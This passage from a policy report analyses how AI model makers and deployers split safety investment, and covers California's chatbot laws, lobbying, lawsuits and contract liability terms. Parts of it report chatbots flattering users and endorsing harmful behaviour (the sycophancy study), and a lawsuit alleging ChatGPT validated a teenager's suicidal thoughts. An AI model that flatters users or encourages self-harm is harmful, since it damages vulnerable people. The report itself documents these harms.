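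Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In simulations with a floor on the deployer alone, the model maker spent only on performance and left safety to the deployer. They found that backfiring still occurs if the market would reward some investment in both without a rule, and if work on one does not make the other too much more expensive. It does not occur when the rule covers the model maker alone.

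The assumption that deployers are as good at safety work as model makers is doubtful. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that companies adapting a model may disable its safety features by accident, or may lack the access they need to make it safe. We can represent this by doubling the deployer's cost, so that c₁ is 2. Without a rule, safety is then 0.375 and the model maker earns 0.125. Under a floor of 0.36, the model maker can no longer stop safety work altogether, because the deployer would leave. But it can still raise its profit to 0.176 by cutting its contribution from 0.25 to 0.06.

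### Five rules compared

The table adds three rules to the example with equal costs and an equal split. Final safety is the safety level of the product customers receive.

| Rule | Model maker's safety work | Final safety | Model maker earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 for the deployer | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
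| Floor of 0.5 for the model maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the deployer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the deployer alone must reach a safety level of 1, it receives 0.5 in revenue and will spend no more than that. Spending 0.5 buys √0.5, or about 0.707, of safety. The model maker has to supply the other 0.293 at a cost of 0.086, which leaves it 0.414. This strict rule gives the model maker its best result in the table. A model maker that supports tough regulation of "AI uses" may therefore be asking for a law that its customers would pay for.

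A floor of 0.5 for the model maker alone reverses the positions. The deployer adds its usual 0.25, so safety reaches 0.75. The model maker pays 0.25 for its safety work out of revenue of 0.375, while the deployer pays only 0.0625. Each company would therefore prefer the law to fall on the other.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) found a similar conflict over government policies that encourage deployers to compete on quality. These policies benefit consumers and raise the model maker's profits, but they tend to reduce deployers' profits.

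In practice, a model maker may not be able to take this much of its customers' profit. In the game, the deployer has no other supplier, so it will accept any profit above zero. Many of Anthropic's customers have no multiyear contract, and a deployer left with almost no profit would look for another model. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold where switching is difficult, such as when a deployer has spent months testing its product on one model.

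### Why both companies might want a law

The rule in the last row of the table binds both companies. Each contributes 0.5 of safety at a cost of 0.25 and receives half of the revenue of 1, leaving a profit of 0.25, a third more than it would earn with no rule. No other combination of safety investments would give the two companies a larger total profit.

They do not reach this result by themselves because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. A promise to contribute 0.5 each would not solve the problem. If the model maker went first, the deployer could contribute only 0.25 and earn 0.3125, more than the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its word. The model maker would be left with 0.125. It can foresee this, so it does not make the larger investment. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

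A law can act as a commitment device by binding a party to a later action it would otherwise be tempted to skip. The model maker can safely invest 0.5 because the law will require the deployer to do its part. Together, the companies would pay up to 0.125 for such a law, the difference between their combined profits with and without it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies publicly call for regulation. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it against any company's behavior.

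The regulator does not need to set the floors exactly right to help both companies. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split in which both companies receive something, raising both contributions slightly above their unregulated level makes both better off. In the equal-split example, floors of 0.3 and 0.6 would raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.21. But with floors above 0.75 and 1.5, both would earn less than with no rule, and with floors above 1 and 2, they would leave the market.

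A model maker that gains from a joint rule may still not campaign for it, because it earns 0.25 under that rule but 0.414 if the deployer alone must reach the same level of safety. If the legislature is seriously considering a deployer-only law, the model maker has reason to prefer it. The model maker should support the joint rule when the realistic alternatives are no law or a law aimed at model makers. A deployer should likewise prefer the joint rule to no law, but would rather see a law that binds only the model maker.

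A detailed contract might achieve the same thing as a law. Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies in their model use a simple contract that only divides the revenue, and that a contract with safety requirements could raise both companies' profits. Some real indemnities and procurement terms may serve this purpose. The case for a law is stronger when one company cannot check the other's work, or when a model maker has thousands of customers and cannot supervise each of them.

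The joint gain also depends on buyers paying more for safer products. If they did not, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and safety floors on both would only add costs. A company that both makes the model and sells the finished product would not get this gain either. It keeps all the revenue, so with the same costs it would choose a safety level of 1 and earn 0.5 without any law. Commitment is therefore a stronger reason to support regulation for companies with business customers than for companies that sell their own applications.

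### One model maker and many competing deployers

Real model makers serve many deployers. The game in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which Laufer and colleagues extended, already allowed for several deployers, but each one's revenue depended only on its own product. In Tsoy's game, the deployers compete. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to run their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, but the model maker loses nothing directly.

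The model maker first decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with it over the fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. The model maker's only benefit from safety work is a higher fee, because deployers will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

If n is the model maker's safety data and k is the amount a deployer adds, that deployer's total safety is

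k + n^ρ

where ρ (rho) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well general safety training transfers to the deployer's own task. The count n treats the safety a model has before extra training as one unit. With a transferability of 0.5, n^ρ is the square root of n, so 25 units of the model maker's data are worth 5 units of a deployer's. But those 25 units help every deployer at once.

### Flat fees against per-token fees

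Tsoy compares two ways to charge for the model. With per-token fees, the deployer pays more than cost for each token, the small piece of text that providers use to measure usage. With flat fees, which Tsoy calls subscription-based, the deployer pays for tokens at cost, plus a fixed sum.

A per-token fee makes each additional sale more expensive for the deployer. It sells less, and some of its customers go to competitors. Handing the model maker $1 therefore costs the deployer more than $1 in profit. A flat fee has no such side effect, because the deployer owes the fixed sum however much it sells. The formulas in the paper give the profit a deployer loses for each $1 it pays in per-token fees above cost:

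R = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

Here m is the number of deployers, and γ (gamma) measures how easily customers substitute one deployer's product for another's, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With 10 deployers and a γ of 0.9, R is 18.4/11.11, or about 1.66. For flat fees, R is 1.

This loss makes safety work less profitable for the model maker. Suppose a safer model is worth an extra $100 to a deployer, and the deployer and the model maker have equal bargaining power. The model maker receives $50 of that with a flat fee but only about $30 with a per-token fee, because a higher per-token fee would hurt the deployer too much.

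The model maker keeps investing until more data would cost more than it brings in from all the deployers together. In the range where the deployers also do some safety work, this gives

n = (mφρL / R)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where φ (phi) is the model maker's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and L is the cost of a unit of safety data to a deployer divided by its cost to the model maker. Only R differs between the two kinds of fee, so flat fees multiply the model maker's investment by R^(1/(1 − ρ)). With a transferability of 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the investment is 1.66², or about 2.7, times as large.

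Suppose the model maker and the deployers have equal bargaining power, data costs both sides the same, and each deployer wants a total safety level of 6. The last row of the table shows the investment that would maximize the two sides' combined profit.

| Arrangement | Model maker's n | Each deployer adds | Total safety | Data that all the companies buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token fees | 2.28 | 4.49 | 6 | 46.2 |
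| Flat fees | 6.25 | 3.5 | 6 | 40.3 |
| Best for the companies together | 25 | 1 | 6 | 34 |

Total safety is the same in every row because the deployers add safety work until the model reaches the level they want, so they do less when the model maker does more. In this range, flat fees make safety cheaper, because one company does work that ten would otherwise repeat, but the product is no safer for customers.

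The product does become safer if the model maker invests so much in safety that the deployers stop adding any of their own. Even then, the effect is smaller than you would expect from the figure of 2.7. If accident costs halve whenever total safety doubles, flat fees raise the model maker's investment by about 40% and total safety by about 18%.

### Rules and liability when deployers compete

Tsoy finds that a floor does not backfire. One below the deployers' own target changes nothing, and a higher one makes them do more without leading the model maker to do less. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simpler costs they assume and to the lack of competition and bargaining in their game.

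This happens because of how deployers behave without a rule. In the earlier game, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the model maker does, so a model maker that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor forces the deployer to make up the difference, so the model maker can do less and rely on the deployer for the rest. Tsoy's deployers always make up the difference, so a weak floor doesn't give the model maker a new opportunity. An outsider could look for evidence of either pattern by checking whether deployers cut back their own testing when a supplier releases a safer model. If they do, Tsoy's version is the better guide, and weak rules on deployers are less likely to backfire.

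Both papers do agree that a rule binding only the model maker benefits deployers and hurts the model maker. In the flat-fee example, if an audit requirement forced the model maker to raise n from 6.25 to 25, each deployer would save 2.5 units of data and pay 1.25 units more in fees, so the ten together would gain 12.5. The model maker would collect 12.5 more in fees but spend 18.75 more on data, losing 6.25, which is less than the deployers would gain. Deployers therefore have a reason to support audits of their suppliers, though Tsoy warns that a very strict requirement could drive the model maker out of the market.

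Liability works differently because the companies can pass it on. Tsoy finds that if a law moves some existing accident costs from deployers to the model maker, the model maker raises its fees to match, and safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. A model maker that can reprice its contracts should therefore care less about who is liable than about whether the law adds new liability. New liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, the added cost makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

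These results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more safety data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the analysis is of little use for judging laws such as California's SB 53, which addresses them. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. Adding rival model makers would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided switching between them is costly.

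The paper's term "subscription" can also mislead. The flat fees in Tsoy's analysis come from businesses that negotiate with the model maker, pay separately for tokens and can add their own safety training. Someone who pays a fixed monthly price for a chatbot does none of these things. The advantage of flat fees is therefore no reason to expect a company with millions of individual subscribers to invest more in safety than one that charges businesses by the token.

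## Companies that sell subscriptions to the public

When hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, even rare harms affect many of them. If one user in a million came to serious harm each week, that would be about 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites OpenAI data suggesting that roughly 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their symptoms, but the figure gives an idea of how many vulnerable people use it. Harm is also easy to document, because a conversation leaves a written record that a family can take to a court or a newspaper.

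Users are poor judges of a chatbot's safety. They can tell within minutes whether it writes well, but not how it will reply months later to a teenager in crisis. Many also like sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even though it can harm them. Cheng and colleagues (2026), whose paper in *Science* the committee describes, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users also came to trust such models more and wanted to keep using them. Some chatbot users may therefore prefer the less safe product, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who would choose the good car if they could recognize it.

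### How advertising changes the value of a user's time

A company that relies on subscriptions has mixed incentives to keep people talking to its AI. Frequent users are less likely to cancel, and free users who form a habit may start to pay. But each extra hour of use adds computing costs and brings in no extra fee.

Advertising can turn a limit on free users' time from a saving into a larger loss. Suppose an hour of chat costs 5 cents to run. A rule that cut each free user's time by an hour a day would save the company 5 cents per user per day. If the company showed ten advertisements an hour and earned 2 cents from each, the same rule would also remove 20 cents of revenue, for a net loss of 15 cents per user per day, or about $5.5 billion a year across 100 million users.

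Advertising also gives the company a reason to remember what users say, since personal details help it choose advertisements. A company that sells advertising is likely to resist limits on how long people use the product, what it remembers about them and how it targets advertisements more than one that sells only subscriptions. It is likely to resist these limits most for adults, who make up most of the audience and have more to spend.

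### The California bills of 2025

Publishing a policy on catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires, costs a large company little and doesn't change what subscribers see. In August 2026, OpenAI even asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Child-safety rules, however, affect the product. An age check can mistake a paying adult for a teenager, and a time limit ends conversations that users want to continue.

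In 2025 California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots, which they defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fit this definition. One of the bills, SB 243, required companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. It let an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

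AB 1064 went much further. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A general-purpose model can produce almost any text, so a developer could rarely be sure of complying and might have had to exclude minors altogether. Legislators had already narrowed the bill, which originally also required parents' written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

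*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several trade associations opposed both bills at first and then backed SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. By then legislators had weakened SB 243 and dropped its independent audits. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed AB 1064 and called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable." TechNet, another trade association, continued to criticize both bills. Its representative complained in the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* that SB 243 would cover general tools like Gemini. A group of startups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator asked the governor to veto both bills, arguing that small companies could not afford the lawsuits.

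Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and the company praised the signing of SB 243. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored AB 1064, dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger" in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. OpenAI's choice fits the checklist because SB 243 had little effect on its business, while AB 1064, the realistic alternative, could have cut it off from every user under 18.

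Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. AB 1064's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, attacked the timing in a press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The announcement also suggests that companies may have a commercial reason to accept age checks despite their cost, because a company that can tell adults from children can sell adults a less restricted product.

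### OpenAI's change of side

After the veto, the alternatives were a new bill, which Newsom had promised to work on for 2026, and a ballot measure Common Sense Media was pursuing that would have gone directly to voters. OpenAI had a rival measure, and on January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the joint measure would require age checks and parental controls, and would prohibit simulated romance with children and advertising targeted at them.

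Other child-safety groups criticized the measure and argued that such rules should go through the legislature. The two sponsors dropped it, but legislators started a new bill, SB 1119, from its framework. OpenAI had therefore helped write the outline of the law it later negotiated. A year earlier, OpenAI had favored a federal freeze on state AI laws, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026).

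Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Its short name, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. The table compares the version the Assembly committee analyzed in June with the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces.

| Provision for users under 18 | June 2026 version | Signed law |
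|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
| Lawsuits by families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |
| Advertisements during a chat | Companies must prevent product advertisements | Allowed if they match the current session; no targeting with personal information |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off unless a parent consents | The same under 16; may be on for ages 16 and 17 with safeguards |
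| Push notifications | Off during set hours | Off unless a parent turns them on |
| Time limits unless a parent changes them | One hour per session, two hours a day | The same |

Most of these changes favored the companies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to punitive damages, the burden of audits, and a broad ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. The final law instead lists specific conduct, including excessive praise, claims to be conscious, and discouraging a child from taking breaks. But the notification rule became stricter, and the time limits stayed despite TechNet's objection that they made little sense for a 17-year-old doing schoolwork.

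In a late change on Friday, August 28, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report summarized in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendment. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill. The letter listed age checks, audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising among the key provisions OpenAI supported, but not the right to sue. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the company being more concerned about lawsuits than audits.

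OpenAI told Forlini that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the talks. The talks were private, and a person familiar with them could not say which points were the most contentious, so most of what is known about what Google and Meta wanted comes from the trade associations that represent large technology companies. Both companies had already added protections for teenagers to their products. Meta's included daily time limits and chat summaries for parents, while Google tightened its content rules for teenage Gemini users.

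Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, secured an exemption from most of the law. A company with such a ban is exempt if it checks users' ages and explains publicly how it does so. Chatbots that an employer offers only to its own staff are also exempt. The law therefore places little burden on a company that earns most of its income from businesses.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, may benefit from the same exemption. It announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, after several families sued it. Keeping those users would have been expensive for a company that sells companionship, because Adam's Law requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. These restrictions cost a general assistant less. OpenAI told Newsom that nearly nine in ten teenagers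 on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, although the same teenagers may also use it for company.

Ten days before the letter, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and automatic protections. It had therefore already done much of its spending on compliance. The audit rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032, so for now it will place little burden on small competitors.

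On the same day, Newsom signed a stricter law for social media companies, which bars them from offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI's letter praised SB 1119 for recognizing that "AI is not social media." OpenAI had begun to sell advertisements, so it had reason to make some concessions to avoid being regulated like a social network.

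### Why lawsuits are the largest exposure

Adam's Law lets a public prosecutor seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If one fault affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million for negligence or $1.5 billion for an intentional violation. Unlike SB 53's capped fines, this penalty rises with the number of users, so companies with a mass audience face the largest potential penalties.

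Private parties can also sue consumer companies directly. A model maker in Tsoy's analysis could pass liability costs on to deployers through its fees, but a chatbot company cannot recover those costs from its free users. Each free user slightly raises the chance of a costly lawsuit and, without advertising, brings in no income.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict liability would make OpenAI responsible for a defective product even if the company had been careful.

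One San Francisco judge will manage *Raine v. OpenAI* together with other ChatGPT cases, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The group began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had grown to 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible in these cases remains unsettled, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

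The 33 current cases alone would not threaten a company of OpenAI's size. If it paid $10 million in each, the total would be $330 million, less than 1% of its annualized revenue. A ruling that ChatGPT's design is defective would be a larger danger, because many more users could then sue and OpenAI might have to change the product for everyone.

Judges have refused to end suits against chatbot companies early in at least two cases. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words in a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. The judge rejected this defense at an early stage, and the parties later settled. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a family's similar suit in state court was not enough reason to dismiss its federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s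 suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI is also contesting liability for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone beforehand, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of false advertising for telling parents and others that its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. They made similar claims against Meta, which settled in August. In March, social media companies had lost trials in New Mexico and California over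 harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The accusation about engagement becomes easier to believe when a chatbot company starts to earn money from attention.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to describe their safety practices for AI companions. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among them. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so a company with that revenue model can still face a consumer inquiry.

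A company with this much exposure might accept strict oversight in return for a cap on damages, as nuclear operators did. OpenAI has supported a state bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Adam's Law does not limit liability. It leaves every other legal duty in place, so a company that obeys it can still face a product liability suit.

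### Whether a trusted standard would help a mass brand

The biggest consumer brand arguably should want strict rules, because it has the most to lose from a scandal, including one that a careless competitor causes. Parents and schools may also judge chatbots differently from the teenagers who use them. The Los Angeles Unified School District supported SB 1119, and a legal minimum could reassure a school that cannot test chatbots itself.

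There is little evidence that users change chatbots for safety reasons. Some did switch after Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but that dispute was about the government's use of AI, not the chatbot's safety for its users. The findings on sycophancy suggest the opposite, since flattery made people want to use a model more. ChatGPT has also kept a very large audience through more than a year of lawsuits and bad publicity, although it might have grown faster without them.

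The order of events suggests that legal pressure matters more than demand from subscribers. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI gave up its users under 18 after several suits, which is hard to explain as an attempt to attract customers. Such a company probably values a legal standard mainly for calming parents and politicians, so it is likely to prefer rules that parents notice and that don't change the product for adults.

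### What to expect from a consumer company

These predictions are for a company with a large free audience, some paying subscribers and a growing advertising business. "Narrow" means the company will support the general aim but ask for exceptions or weaker terms.

| Rule | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy on catastrophic risk | Accept | Opposition to a bill that asks for little else |
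| Incident reports | Accept if limited to actual harm | Support for reporting near misses too |
| Age checks and parental controls | Accept | Opposition from a company that already has them |
| Independent audits | Accept if infrequent and confidential | A request for yearly or public audits |
| Limits on minors' time, memory and advertising | Narrow | Support with no exceptions |
| Duty of care | Narrow to a list of specific harms | Support for an open-ended duty |
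| The same limits for adults | Fight | Support from a company that sells advertising |
| Private lawsuits with punitive damages | Fight | Support without a cap on damages |
| Ban on chatbots "foreseeably capable" of harming minors | Fight | Support from a company that still serves minors |
| Power to block a release | Fight, or ask for a short time limit | Support for an open-ended hold |
| Federal preemption | Seek it, on terms the company already meets | A defense of separate state rules |

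The prediction about adults may soon be tested, because Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, has asked California to extend the protections in SB 1119 to all users.

Which standards a company resists probably depends on its mix of income. Google and Meta, which depend on advertising, are likely to resist limits on ad targeting and time spent on their products more than OpenAI does. A companion service will probably fight restrictions on emotional attachment, or stop serving minors to avoid them. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from businesses, so concessions on teenagers cost it less than they did in 2025. If advertising becomes a large part of its income, it will probably be less willing to accept limits on how long people use ChatGPT and what it may do with their conversations.

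## Companies that sell model access to businesses

Banks and hospitals often have to ask a chatbot company for evidence that its product is safe, because they answer to their own regulators, whereas few subscribers ask for it. In 2023, US banking regulators issued joint guidance telling banks that hiring an outside supplier does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and legally. A US hospital needs a signed agreement with any company that handles patients' records on its behalf. OpenAI therefore barred business customers, in its May 2025 agreement with them, from processing such records without signing a separate healthcare addendum.

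The buyer may also have to pay when the model makes a mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The award was only about C$800, but a bank whose model wrongly refused thousands of loans could owe far more.

A business that uses a model through an API cannot examine the model's parameters or training data. It can test the model on its own work, but it has no easy way to find out which of the developer's employees can read its data or how quickly the developer fixes security flaws. Like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, the business might pay more for quality if it could recognize it. An independent audit can provide some of the missing evidence, and the developer can show the same report to thousands of customers.

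### Who pays when the model is wrong

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example, whose application writes up doctors' notes, pays Anthropic $2 million a year for model access on standard terms. The model leaves a drug allergy out of a note, a patient is badly hurt, and the firm pays $10 million to settle the patient's claim.

The firm would probably recover little or none of this from Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic supplies the output "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate. Even if the firm proved that Anthropic was negligent, the terms would limit its damages to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, here $2 million, and exclude lost business.

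The patient never agreed to those terms and could sue Anthropic directly, without any cap. Anthropic could then require the firm to defend it and pay any judgment if the claim related to data the firm had supplied or to a use that broke Anthropic's rules. That data might include the patient's record. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement put more of this risk on the customer, who had to cover any third-party claim related to its application. The customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, goes further and requires customers to cover third-party claims about any use of its services. None of the three companies caps what a customer may owe under these promises.

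The outcome would be very different if the application had reproduced a medical publisher's text and the publisher had sued the firm for $10 million. All three companies offer an uncapped indemnity against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, and Anthropic's also covers claims about its training data. A developer can probably carry this risk more cheaply than its customers because only the developer knows what it trained the model on.

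Competition may have helped spread these indemnities. Anthropic announced its own in late 2023, joining Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Google, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*. Smaller suppliers often offer less protection. The contract-data company TermScout reported in March 2025 that only 33% of AI vendors offered an intellectual property indemnity, while 88% capped their liability.

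OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude claims from its indemnity if the customer ignored or switched off relevant filters and safety features, and AWS has a similar exclusion. This gives customers a financial reason to leave those safeguards on, at least where copyright is concerned.

The table compares the standard terms. Entries marked with an asterisk come from OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, which OpenAI has since replaced with one dated January 1, 2026. According to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the new agreement keeps the 12-month cap.

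| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS, for its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over output | Anthropic pays, no cap | OpenAI pays, no cap | AWS pays, no cap |
| Most the supplier owes for other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct* | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
| Outside claims the customer must cover | Those about its data or a forbidden use | Those about its data, its application or a breach of the agreement* | Those about any use of the services |
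| High-stakes uses | Human oversight and disclosure if consumers see the output | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Risk assessment, testing and human oversight |
| Examples of forbidden uses | Building a competing model | Building a competing model; bypassing safeguards* | Disinformation; weapons that kill without human control |

Large buyers can negotiate better terms. In the terms it gave US government buyers in April 2026, OpenAI removed the customer's duty to cover third-party claims and removed the cap on its liability for deaths and injuries caused by its own negligence.

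Buying through a cloud company does not necessarily move the risk to that company. Claude customers on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, accept Anthropic's indemnity and its 12-month cap, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS extended its own indemnity in August 2026, but only to more Amazon services (ConductAtlas, 2026). Google Cloud also lists only Google's own foundation models as covered by its indemnity.

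The developers leave most of the responsibility for high-stakes decisions with the deployer. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but tells users to verify its output and not to rely mainly on it for decisions about patients. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for the actions its AI agents take for them. In its responsible AI policy, AWS (2025) requires customers to assess the risks and add human oversight when they use AI for decisions on matters such as medical diagnosis, hiring or credit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also has extra requirements for high-risk uses, but the company's *Usage policy update* limits them to output that consumers see, so they would not apply to an insurer's internal analysis.

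These contracts keep D small in the expression F + vQ + pD when the loss falls only on a customer. The developer still faces some risk from a flaw that hurts many customers at once. If all of Anthropic's business customers were on standard terms, their liability caps would total more than $26 billion, based on its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Tsoy assumes that deployers bear the costs of accidents, which is close to what these contracts provide. Tsoy also finds that a model maker would pass on new liability through its fees, which is plausible. Anthropic can change its published prices on 30 days' notice, and can change its terms immediately in response to a new law. But its contracts could not limit what it owes to injured people who are not its customers.

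### Questionnaires, certificates and insurance

Before signing, a large buyer typically sends the supplier a security questionnaire about encryption, staff access and how long the supplier keeps data. If each of Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers sent a questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, answering them all would take 238,000 hours, a year's work for about 120 people. A standard audit report can replace many of those answers.

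The answers may also give the buyer little legal protection. Under AWS's customer agreement, neither side is bound by additional terms in a response to a questionnaire or a request for proposals. A buyer that wants to rely on an answer has to get it into the contract.

Anthropic offers customers' security, legal and procurement teams its certifications and its SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers request its latest security audit once a year if they kept it confidential. It also let them claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, up to the 12-month cap if OpenAI failed to follow its security measures, but not if its models gave wrong answers.

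To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, a company must show an outside auditor that it has a working system for managing AI risks, with clear responsibilities, impact assessments and regular reviews. AWS announced its certification in late 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages its work, so a certified company can still release an unsafe model.

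An audit can pay for itself with very few sales. Suppose one costs $2 million a year and the developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after computing costs. The developer would need $5 million in additional sales a year to cover the audit, so winning or keeping one of Anthropic's $10 million customers would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that business buyers consider security and safety when choosing a model supplier. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 US corporate technology buyers in 2024. As reasons for changing suppliers, 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The survey also combined security with safety, so the 46% figure cannot show how much buyers care about either one. Menlo found in 2025 that only 11% of companies had switched suppliers in the previous year, so an audit may matter most when a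 company first chooses a supplier.

Insurance may not cover the losses that the contracts leave with deployers. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional advisers. Insurers can spread the cost of one client's accident across many others, but they cannot easily do so if a single faulty model causes losses for thousands of clients.

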